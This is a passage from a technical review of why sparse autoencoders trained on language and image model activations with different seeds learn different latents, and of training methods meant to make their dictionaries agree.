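**Too few latents.** When 80 latents have to represent 800 features, most features don't get their own latent in any one run. Runs can differ in which features they represent and in how they merge the rest. But the scores of 0.75 and 0.60 overstate how much these SAEs learned, because chance alone produces high similarities when there are few dimensions. A closely related experiment with the same numbers of features and latents used 20-dimensional activations and had scores of 0.74 and 0.62. By a rough calculation, 80 random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.67 against 800 random features and about 0.5 against another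 80 random directions. These results therefore show that a shortage of latents prevents good recovery, but they are weak evidence of how much runs would agree in a language model with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into clusters and drew all the active features for each example from one cluster. Agreement between runs rose slightly, from 0.62 with a single cluster to 0.67 with 100, while the match to the true features stayed at about 0.74.

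Rare features suffer most from the shortage. To imitate language, Song and colleagues made some clusters much more common than others, then counted how many of the 80 latents matched features in each cluster. The number $D_i$ for cluster $i$ followed a power law in the cluster's frequency $p_i$:

$$D_i \propto p_i^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4$$

A cluster ten times as common as another therefore gets about 25 times as many latents. If there are ten clusters of 80 features each, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the most common cluster would get about 38 latents and the rarest one or two. The SAEs also recovered features in common clusters more accurately.

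In a larger simulation, with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, latents that fired more often were more similar across runs. Song and colleagues argue that a single SAE can have more latents than it needs for common topics and too few for rare ones. This would explain why rare latents on Pythia-160M match less well between runs, but not why many of the unmatched latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs fired often.

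### A free choice of directions in a shared subspace

Two dictionaries can also describe the same region of activation space with different vectors. For example, three latent directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane can reach any point in it, using at most two directions at a time with non-negative weights. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another set that works equally well, but each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest original one, a cosine similarity of 0.5. None of the latents would match at the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane.

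Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to test whether this kind of ambiguity could make latents unstable. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in one plane. Each example was the sum of eight features. They then trained TopK SAEs on these examples from several seeds.

The 80 unrestricted features recurred in almost every run and closely matched the true directions. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. They fall far short of the spark condition, which for $k = 8$ requires every set of 16 features to be linearly independent, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The same difference between the two groups appeared when the researchers changed $k$ and the dimension of the shared subspace.

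Rotation within the plane can't fully explain such a low figure. A direction in the plane matches every other direction within about 46 degrees on either side, which is about a quarter of the circle. If 20 latents lay in the plane at random angles, nearly every latent from another run would match one of them. Many of the learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in some of the unrestricted features. This fits with what Gerasimov and colleagues also found, that the subspaces learned from different seeds were clearly more alike than chance would produce, but not identical.

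When latents are free to point in any direction within a subspace, separate runs can differ much more if the subspace has more dimensions. In ten dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 less than 1% of the time, so runs could share a subspace and still have few matching latents.

The true features in the plane were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples with exactly one unstable latent active, took the part of each activation that the other latents did not account for, and clustered the results. Using the cluster centres as decoder vectors brought the unstable latents much closer to the true features. The procedure required knowing how many features lay in the plane, and retraining the encoder afterwards did not improve reconstruction. The ordinary training loss therefore does little to favour the true directions.

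**The same pattern in GPT-2.** To see whether real SAEs behave similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that stable and unstable latents occupy. They measured the effective rank of each group, which is roughly the number of dimensions its decoder vectors use:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\right), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

The singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how far the vectors spread along each of their main directions. If they spread equally along 10 directions and not at all along others, the effective rank is 10. The comparison used groups of equal size so that the number of latents wouldn't affect the result. Stable latents had an effective rank of roughly 620, about 0.81 times the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Unstable latents had an effective rank of roughly 500, or 0.65 times the dimensions, and those that recurred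 in at most 1% of runs had an effective rank of about 450.

These subspaces were similar across seeds. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run accounted for the unstable latents in other runs nearly as well as for those in the same run. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked about as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the SAE it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 0.7.

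These results are good evidence that unstable latents are not scattered at random through activation space. The match with the artificial experiment is fairly loose, though, because a region of 450 or 500 dimensions out of 768 is very different from a two-dimensional plane in a 32-dimensional space. Two runs can share such a broad region without learning the same features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results support one possible mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real model.

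### Concepts that vary continuously

The explanations so far have assumed that a model contains a definite list of features, each with its own direction, but some concepts may not have this form. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents dates, colours, temperatures and other quantities that vary continuously. The activations for such a concept tend to lie on a manifold, here a curve or curved surface with few dimensions. Days of the week, for instance, form a loop. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this shape.

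An SAE has to describe the curve with a limited number of straight directions, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, the most compact, the same small group of latents is active at every point and spans the subspace that contains the curve. In shattering, different latents cover separate stretches of the curve. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

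The researchers first trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents each on mixtures of 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Capture was best at about four active latents per input and worse with fewer or more. They then trained five types of SAE on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the selected group reconstructed the concept's shape. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so these SAEs were in the diluted state. For the concept of a year, most of the SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit, firing at ten-year intervals, and others that carried information about the decade.

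Bhalla and colleagues suggest that disagreement between seeds follows from this geometry. If a group of latents captures a curve together, many different bases span the same subspace. If each latent covers one piece of the curve, the pieces can begin and end in different places. One run might have a latent for the 1940s while another has one centred on 1940. Neither choice is wrong, because the model has no boundary there. The uniqueness theorem would then not apply even with unlimited data, because there would be no finite list of true features to recover.

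The idea is plausible, but the paper's experiments vary the architecture, dictionary size and sparsity, and do not test whether latents on these curves are less likely to recur under a new seed. Two runs can also divide a simple curve at different points and still agree at the 0.7 threshold. For example, seven evenly spaced latents around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so any direction on the circle is within 26 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.90. Continuous concepts can cause mismatches at this threshold only if the latents are further apart, the shape has more dimensions, or the latents also carry unrelated content.

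The same work identifies a weakness in the usual way of comparing dictionaries, by decoder cosine. This measure failed to separate the latents for colours, days of the week and temperature into three groups, but statistics on which latents fired together, or avoided firing together, separated them clearly. Two runs might therefore represent the same concept with recognisably similar groups of latents even if few individual decoder vectors match.

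### Features that contain other features

Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, which help explain how the loss can favour features other than the obvious ones. For two latents with non-negative activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and an angle $\theta$ between their decoder vectors, one condition is

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min_{z_1 = 0} \tilde z_2,\; \max_{z_1 = 0} \tilde z_2\right], \qquad \tilde z_2 = \frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}.$$

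Here $\bar z_2$ is the average activation of the second latent, so $\tilde z_2$ is −1 whenever that latent is inactive. The minimum and maximum cover only inputs where the first latent is inactive. If the second latent sometimes fires strongly on those inputs and sometimes not at all, the range is wide and the condition is easy to satisfy.

Suppose the first latent represents dogs and the second represents labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is never active without the dog latent. The range then shrinks to the single value −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two latents would have to point in exactly the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate dog and labrador latents if the labrador latent is active only when the dog latent is.

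Training can remove the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive. It can replace the dog latent with one for each breed, or keep a dog latent that stops firing on labradors, which is feature absorption. If a dictionary has room for two such latents, one run could learn "labradors" and "other dogs" while another learns "poodles" and "other dogs". This is an inference from the theory, since Dorrell doesn't test whether the solution varies with the seed. The trends with sparsity and training length also make absorption an unlikely main cause of seed dependence.

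Real SAEs appear to satisfy the condition. Dorrell tested about 3,700 frequently active latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 with OpenWebText and found no violations among 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when the SAE processed French, German or computer code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that satisfies it may not be optimal. It also doesn't show how many different dictionaries would satisfy it. Dorrell derived the condition for the L1 penalty without an encoder, so it may not apply to TopK SAEs.

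### Uniqueness when reconstruction is imperfect

Nelson and colleagues offer a theory that allows for reconstruction errors. They begin with an impossibility theorem showing that two SAEs with the same dictionary can still describe the same input differently. In their construction, two pairs of decoder vectors lie in the same plane. An encoder can use either pair to reach any point in the plane, so two encoders can produce the same reconstruction with different latents active.

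The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The dictionary in the proof would be a poor model of real activations, because all its vectors lie in a subspace of only $k$ dimensions. Still, real SAEs show a similar gap between how well their dictionaries agree and how well their activations agree. For two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with $k = 40$, the average cosine similarity of matched decoder vectors was 0.81, but on a typical token only about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same in both.

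Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the latent activations are nearly unique. It replaces the spark condition with a version of the restricted isometry property, which requires that decoding changes the length of a sparse vector $z$ only slightly:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

With a small $\delta$, this provides the safety margin that the spark condition lacks. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ are two descriptions of an input, and both reconstruct it to within a distance $\epsilon$. Their reconstructions can be at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and the property then gives

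$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

Small errors can therefore cause only small differences between descriptions. The classical property must hold for every possible combination of latents, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that arise from pairs of inputs in the data, so researchers can estimate it from a sample.

This argument covers two descriptions that use the same dictionary. To extend it to two separately trained dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues also assume that latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together, and that their activation values vary enough within each combination. After the paper's acceptance, they formalised the main parts of the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, and found that their original assumption about the values was too weak. The theorem holds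 under the stronger assumption that the values fill a region with positive volume.

The theorem guarantees an exact match only in the limit of zero reconstruction error. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length one, so the theorem doesn't show that SAEs with this much error must agree closely. It does explain why better reconstruction alone may not make them agree, since two good reconstructions can still use very different latents if active decoder vectors are close to linearly dependent.

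Experiments in the same paper suggest that something else keeps seeds from agreeing even when the theory's requirements are easier to meet. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, ordinary TopK SAEs from different seeds had an average matched cosine of 0.61. The data included negative coefficients, which a TopK SAE can represent only with a separate latent pointing the opposite way, so these SAEs had too few latents. A modified SAE that allowed negative activations, kept active decoder vectors closer to perpendicular and used a five-step encoder reached 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of those tested but scored 0.80, slightly below the ordinary TopK SAE's 0.81.

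Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining disagreement arises because training converges before it finds the best solution, though they acknowledge that the dictionaries may also be too small. If they are right, some runs should have a measurably higher loss than others, and the runs with the lowest loss should agree more. But if runs with very different dictionaries consistently reach the same loss, the data and the training objective do not determine a single dictionary, and better optimisation alone would not make the dictionaries agree.

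## What unstable features do, and whether findings carry over to another seed

If the latents that don't recur in other seeds contribute little, a team loses little by working from one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by removing latents from an SAE and measuring the damage, and found that removing stable latents caused most of it. But some unstable latents respond to recognisable features of text, and even when an average is stable across seeds, a particular finding may not hold in another seed's SAE.

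### Removing stable and unstable latents

The experiment used the stable and unstable latents from the 96-seed set-up. To mask a set of latents $M$, the researchers set their activations to zero and left the rest of the SAE unchanged:

$$\hat{x}^{(-M)} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i \notin M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

They then computed the explained variance of what remained, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation:

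$$\mathrm{EV}(M) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}^{(-M)} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

In a second test, they replaced the original activation in GPT-2 with the masked reconstruction and measured the change in next-token loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Masking also shortens the reconstruction, so they repeated both tests after rescaling it to its original length.

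Each comparison removed either $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones, drawn at random ten times for each $N$. The unstable sets were larger because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The larger sets more than made up for this difference, removing about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable sets.

Masking unstable latents changed explained variance only slightly, while masking a quarter as many stable latents reduced it much more. The effects on next-token loss followed the same pattern.

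The protocol balances stable and unstable latents by how often they fire, but not by how strongly. Stable latents more often have very large activations, which have a disproportionate effect on squared error. The result therefore shows that stable latents matter more at their usual activation strengths in the SAE, but not that they would matter more than unstable latents firing equally strongly.

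The unstable group was also small. At the average firing rates, about three of the 64 latents active on a token would be unstable and about 38 would be stable. Unstable latents could matter more where they are more common, as in the largest dictionary for layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### What each group responds to

Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B read 15 passages for each latent, write an explanation, and use it to predict which of 14 other passages would activate the latent. The detection score is the share of correct predictions. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

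According to the explanations, unstable latents tended to respond to the surface form of text, such as capital letters, punctuation or words beginning with "Tor". Stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words. One stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and another to reflexive pronouns.

The table gives the share of explanations that contain certain words, grouped by how often the latent recurred. It covers only explanations with a detection score above 0.7.

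| Word in the explanation | Recurs in under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Much of the difference appears between the first two columns. Latents that recur in 5–10% of runs are still rare, but their explanations mention phrases five times as often as those of the least stable group. The second column covers only 220 latents, so its percentages are uncertain by about five points, but the difference between the two columns is much larger than that.

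GPT-5 could often tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone. It was given 50 labelled explanations from each group, without being told what the labels meant, and then classified 100 new ones with 88% accuracy. This doesn't mean that every unstable latent detects a letter pattern, since most of the explanations in the first column don't contain the word "substring". The model that writes the explanations may also describe the spelling of passages when it finds no common meaning in them.

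### Interpretable latents that another seed misses

Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B explain all the latents from two seeds of their Pythia-160M SAE and test each explanation on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well.

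The table shows three latents from the first seed and the partners that one-to-one matching gave them in the second.

| Cosine | First seed | Score | Second seed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.865 | Characters inside longer words, often in other languages | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal and formal text | 0.91 | Punctuation or short words that join clauses | 0.46 |
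| 0.44 | Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations | 0.85 | Punctuation marks | 0.49 |

Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because the first explanation scored well and the second badly, so the pairs show that such cases exist but don't indicate how common they are. The second SAE may still spread information about legal citations over several latents, but it probably has no single latent specific to countries in Supreme Court citations.

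A feature can recur in another seed even when the cosine between the matched latents is low, as with the pair of latents for "yellow". In *Beyond SAEs*, one latent had cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79 with its matches in two other seeds, yet the passages that activated all three most strongly showed the same pattern.

Average effects do not reliably show the importance of latents that matter only in rare cases. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, which is a large increase. The average loss over all tokens would rise by only 0.00002. The masking experiment could not detect such a latent, particularly because it removed random groups of latents and averaged the results. A researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises a rare kind of request would need to test the latent on such requests.

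Training can also move latents toward less reproducible directions. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from latents with reappearance probabilities of at least about 0.3, then trained it briefly. The probabilities of some latents fell. Since training adjusts latents to improve reconstruction, this suggests that some less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

### Good explanations from random transformers

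Detection scores measure whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires, not whether the language model learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its original untrained weights and with two versions whose weights they redrew at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix. One of these versions kept the trained token embeddings, the model's initial vector for each token. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

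The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each version and scored explanations for 100 latents per SAE. The scoring model judged whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

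A random network can produce explainable latents because the text it processes still has structure. The same word enters the network as the same vector each time, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve or even strengthen sparse patterns in their input. An SAE can then learn a latent for one word, and the explanation "this word" will predict that latent's activity well. The noise control removes this regularity, so its scores fall.

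Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in what the latents responded to. They computed the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent, which is low when one or a few tokens account for most of the activity. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. They stress that SAEs on trained models may still find meaningful features, but that high average explanation scores are not enough to show this.

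Agreement across seeds separates trained from random models much better: the stable share collapsed in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2. A high stable share is therefore evidence that the SAE has captured structure the model learned in training.

The reverse inference, that an unstable latent is meaningless, is weaker. Unstable latents in the trained GPT-2, like those of random transformers, tend to respond to simple properties of tokens, and some may reflect the text more than anything the model computes. But the random-transformer control compares whole dictionaries, so it can't show that a particular unstable latent is meaningless. Some probably aren't, such as the latent for Supreme Court citations.

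### Whether removing a matched latent has the same effect

Researchers often test what a latent does by ablating it, which means subtracting its contribution from the model's activations and observing how the output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether ablating a latent's match in another seed's SAE has the same effect. It uses two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector.

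Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and matched them one-to-one with latents in the other four by decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output when the first latent is ablated, and $\delta'$ is the change for its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

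summed over 500 images that neither SAE had trained on. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that passed | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
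| Share of those pairs that passed | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Latents that passed in all four other seeds | 8% | 33% | 58% |

These passes were not due to chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above that threshold failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

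The usual threshold turns out to be too loose for this purpose. Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer where the ablation takes place. There the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations over all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given cosines, the smallest possible error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$. If two latents fire on exactly the same patches in the same proportions but have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, twice the limit. To get below 0.25, the product of $c$ and $\rho$ must be at least 0.87.

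This faster comparison predicted the final result well, with 23 to 34 wrong predictions out of 2,560 in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took about 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the steps both tests share, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the full test. But it missed some differences that arose in later layers. For one pair, the error was 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

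Li also tried to replace a latent with several from the other SAE, in case the second run had split the feature. Even a weighted sum of all the other SAE's latents, fitted to reproduce the first latent's contribution, passed for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched latents in each setting. This result bears on the idea that unstable latents are different directions in a shared subspace. Two SAEs can span much the same subspace, but if their latents fire on different inputs, there may be no fixed combination of one SAE's latents that reproduces the effect of a latent in the other.

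The test doesn't show what share of ablations would carry over in a language model. The three settings also differ in several ways, so the rise from 12% to 70% can't be attributed to the layer alone. The SAEs with the largest number of active latents per patch had the fewest close matches. Li also wanted to test whether matched latents keep their meaning, but could use the image collection's object labels to name only 3 to 65 of the 640 latents per setting, which was too few to tell.

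Other work also suggests that features can agree geometrically without agreeing functionally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features a degraded SAE appeared to recover were causally inert, compared with 9% for an excellent SAE. Some of the inert latents had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with the feature they matched. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that functional measures lagged behind decoder agreement.

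### Localised effects in physics networks

*PhysSAE* makes the stronger claim that a functional finding can carry over to another seed even when almost no individual latents recur. The study trained SAEs on small neural networks that solve six physics equations. Latents matched between SAE seeds had an average cosine of 0.353, and only 1.5% of pairs were above 0.7. With 512 latents in 128 dimensions, the formula for random directions gives a best match of about 0.31, so these dictionaries agreed little more than random ones would.

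For each physical quantity, such as the amplitude of a moving wave, the study ablated the latent whose activity correlated best with it. It then measured what fraction of the points in space and time contained 80% of the resulting change. This fraction averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for the directions of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis. The study concludes that this localisation is a property of the physics network and doesn't depend on a particular dictionary.

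The experiment doesn't show whether localisation is stable across SAE seeds, because it compared different seeds of the physics network, with one SAE for each, rather than the three SAE seeds trained on the same network. The reported stability across networks is also doubtful. The text gives a variation between networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the main results list standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities.

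The comparison with randomly chosen latents of similar strength is also inconsistent about sign. The study defines a negative difference to mean that the chosen latent has the more concentrated effect, but then treats positive differences as favourable. Four of the six equations have positive differences, so by that definition the random latents had the more concentrated effects in those four. Repeating the ablations with all three SAEs that the study had already trained for each network would test the claim directly.

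### Steering, probing and circuits

Steering adds a latent's decoder vector to a model's activations to change its output. For closely matched latents, steering results should carry over to another seed more easily than ablation results, because steering uses only the decoder vector and doesn't depend on when the latent fires. The closest available evidence comes from Jedryszek and Crook, who steered Pythia-70M with latents from two kinds of TopK SAE, one ordinary and one trained with a penalty on large weights.

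They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and used three prompts to test each one that had a valid explanation. A language model judged whether the text had moved toward the latent's described meaning. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the one with the penalty. The penalty also raised the share of live latents that recur across seeds under the strict rule from below 2% to about 35%.

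This is weak evidence that reproducible latents steer better. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the gain mainly to the penalty eliminating about 90% of latents, and they did not steer with matched latents from two seeds. They also excluded 115 of the 300 latents from the penalised SAE because these had no valid explanation. Counting all 115 as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0%, only slightly above the ordinary SAE's.

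A vector that combines many latents may be more stable than any one of them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers Gemma 2 2B by averaging the decoder vectors of latents that form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. When two circuits were found from different draws of example prompts, 58% to 77% of all the connections in either circuit appeared in both, but the resulting steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. The paper's "seeds" changed the prompts and not the SAE, so the result shows only that averaging can reduce the effect of selecting different latents.

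**Probing scores.** In sparse probing, researchers train a simple classifier on one or a few latents to predict a concept such as sentiment. Similar scores from two seeds don't show that the SAEs learned the same latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at their random starting values and found that the best single latent predicted concepts almost as well as in fully trained SAEs, with accuracy differing by 0.001 to 0.07. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A second seed may therefore confirm that a concept can be read from the activations without confirming that a particular latent represents it.

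Circuits are harder to compare because they vary even without an SAE. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly searched GPT-2 for the circuit it uses to compare numbers, with different search settings. Across 330 circuits, the searches selected 464 of 32,491 possible connections at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A study that changes the SAE seed would need to measure this variation first, or it could attribute differences to the dictionary that come from the search.

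Many circuit studies use transcoders, whose latents also depend on the seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million latents recurred in a second run. In most settings, more than half of the recurring latents closely matched individual neurons of the original model. A circuit built from the recurring latents would probably reappear under another seed, but a researcher could have found much of it by studying the neurons directly.

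## Training methods that make dictionaries agree

Most methods for increasing agreement between seeds restrict the dictionaries a single run can learn. Others change the training text or combine several runs. Jedryszek and Crook cite an earlier method from 2024, mutual feature regularisation, in which Marks and colleagues train several SAEs in parallel and encourage them to converge on similar features. Some later studies report large gains, but the studies measure agreement in different ways, and runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the language model.

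### Restricting what one run can learn

The simplest restriction is a penalty on large weights. For TopK SAEs, Jedryszek and Crook add one term to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w \left( \lVert W_{enc} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{dec} \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix $W$. Every decoder vector has a fixed length of one, so the decoder's penalty is constant and the penalty shrinks only the encoder's weights. Latents that contribute little to reconstruction shrink to zero.

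On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the strict share of live latents from below 2% to about 35%, and their average highest cosine from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. At $k = 40$, however, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the strict share amounts to fewer than about 330 shared latents without the penalty and about 600 with it.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same features, but they did not train one. If they are right, the penalty is mainly an automatic way to choose a smaller dictionary, with less coverage. Their MNIST results suggest that the penalty also makes the encoders agree more without making the decoder directions more reproducible. On MNIST, it raised the strict share from 1.7% to 12.5% but slightly lowered the share of latents with a close decoder match.

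Wang and colleagues restrict training by giving the latents an order of importance. Their ordered SAE has to reconstruct each activation from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ord} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell} \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_{1:\ell}$ uses only the active latents among the first $\ell$, and $p(\ell)$ sets the weight of each prefix length in the loss. Early latents appear in almost every term of the loss, so training moves the most useful features to the front. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, apply the same idea to a few nested groups, but latents within a group can still be reordered without changing the loss.

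Wang and colleagues prove that the ordered loss recovers the true features in order of frequency if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and activations are non-negative. But the spark condition already makes the dictionary unique apart from order and scaling, so the theorem mainly adds a guarantee about order. Agreement scores ignore the order of latents, so the ordered loss can raise them only by changing which features the SAE learns.

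Ordered SAEs only partly improve agreement between seeds on language models. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using nine seeds, and measured the average cosine similarity under one-to-one matching. Among the earliest latents, ordered SAEs agreed more than Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen groups. That advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less than both Matryoshka versions. On Pythia-70M, the advantage over random groups ended at about latent 128. Ordered SAEs also take more compute and reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly worse. They may suit an analysis that needs only the most important features, but they are a poor choice for a complete inventory.

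Gerasimov and colleagues used GPT-2 to test two more restrictions on dictionary training. The first, HierarchicalTopK, trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once. At $k = 64$, 71.6% of its latents were stable and 2.8% unstable, compared with 52.2% and 9.8% for ordinary TopK, while explained variance fell only from 0.892 to 0.876. The second changes the loss so that errors count for more in directions where activations vary little. It also reduced instability, but explained variance fell substantially.

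The largest gain from a change to a single run comes from tying the dictionary to the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, first sort the activations into 32,000 clusters and then build every decoder vector from the cluster centres:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \lambda_i \rVert \le \delta$$

The centres $c_j$ stay fixed, and training learns the weights $w_{ij}$ and the small corrections $\lambda_i$. Without the corrections, each decoder vector would be a weighted average of centres and could not point away from the data. The relaxed version allows a limited departure from these averages because the cluster centres do not include the most extreme activations.

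Fel and colleagues tested the method on image models. For DINOv2, they trained four runs of each design and measured the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across runs. Agreement rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal version, while the variance explained hardly changed, at 89.5% and 89.3%. The method requires clustering the data beforehand, and it rules out directions far from any mixture of the cluster centres. It may also be harder to use on text, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on language-model activations.

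### Training on text the model wrote

Another approach changes the SAE's training data rather than the SAE itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested their hypothesis that external text unfamiliar to the model makes SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. They gave each model only the start-of-text token, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained TopK SAEs on the output. They then matched latents one-to-one between two seeds and counted the pairs with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

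SAEs trained on the model's own text agreed as much as or more than SAEs trained on instruction data, which consists of tasks and model answers. On Pythia 2.8B, 29.1% of latents matched with the model's own text, compared with 22.3% with the Alpaca instruction set and 12.8% with FLAN, another instruction set. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text and Alpaca both gave about 71%, ten points more than FLAN. For both models, text from the other Pythia model gave less agreement than the model's own text.

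Few teams train SAEs on instruction data alone, however, and ordinary web text did at least as well in most cases:

| Language model | Its own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

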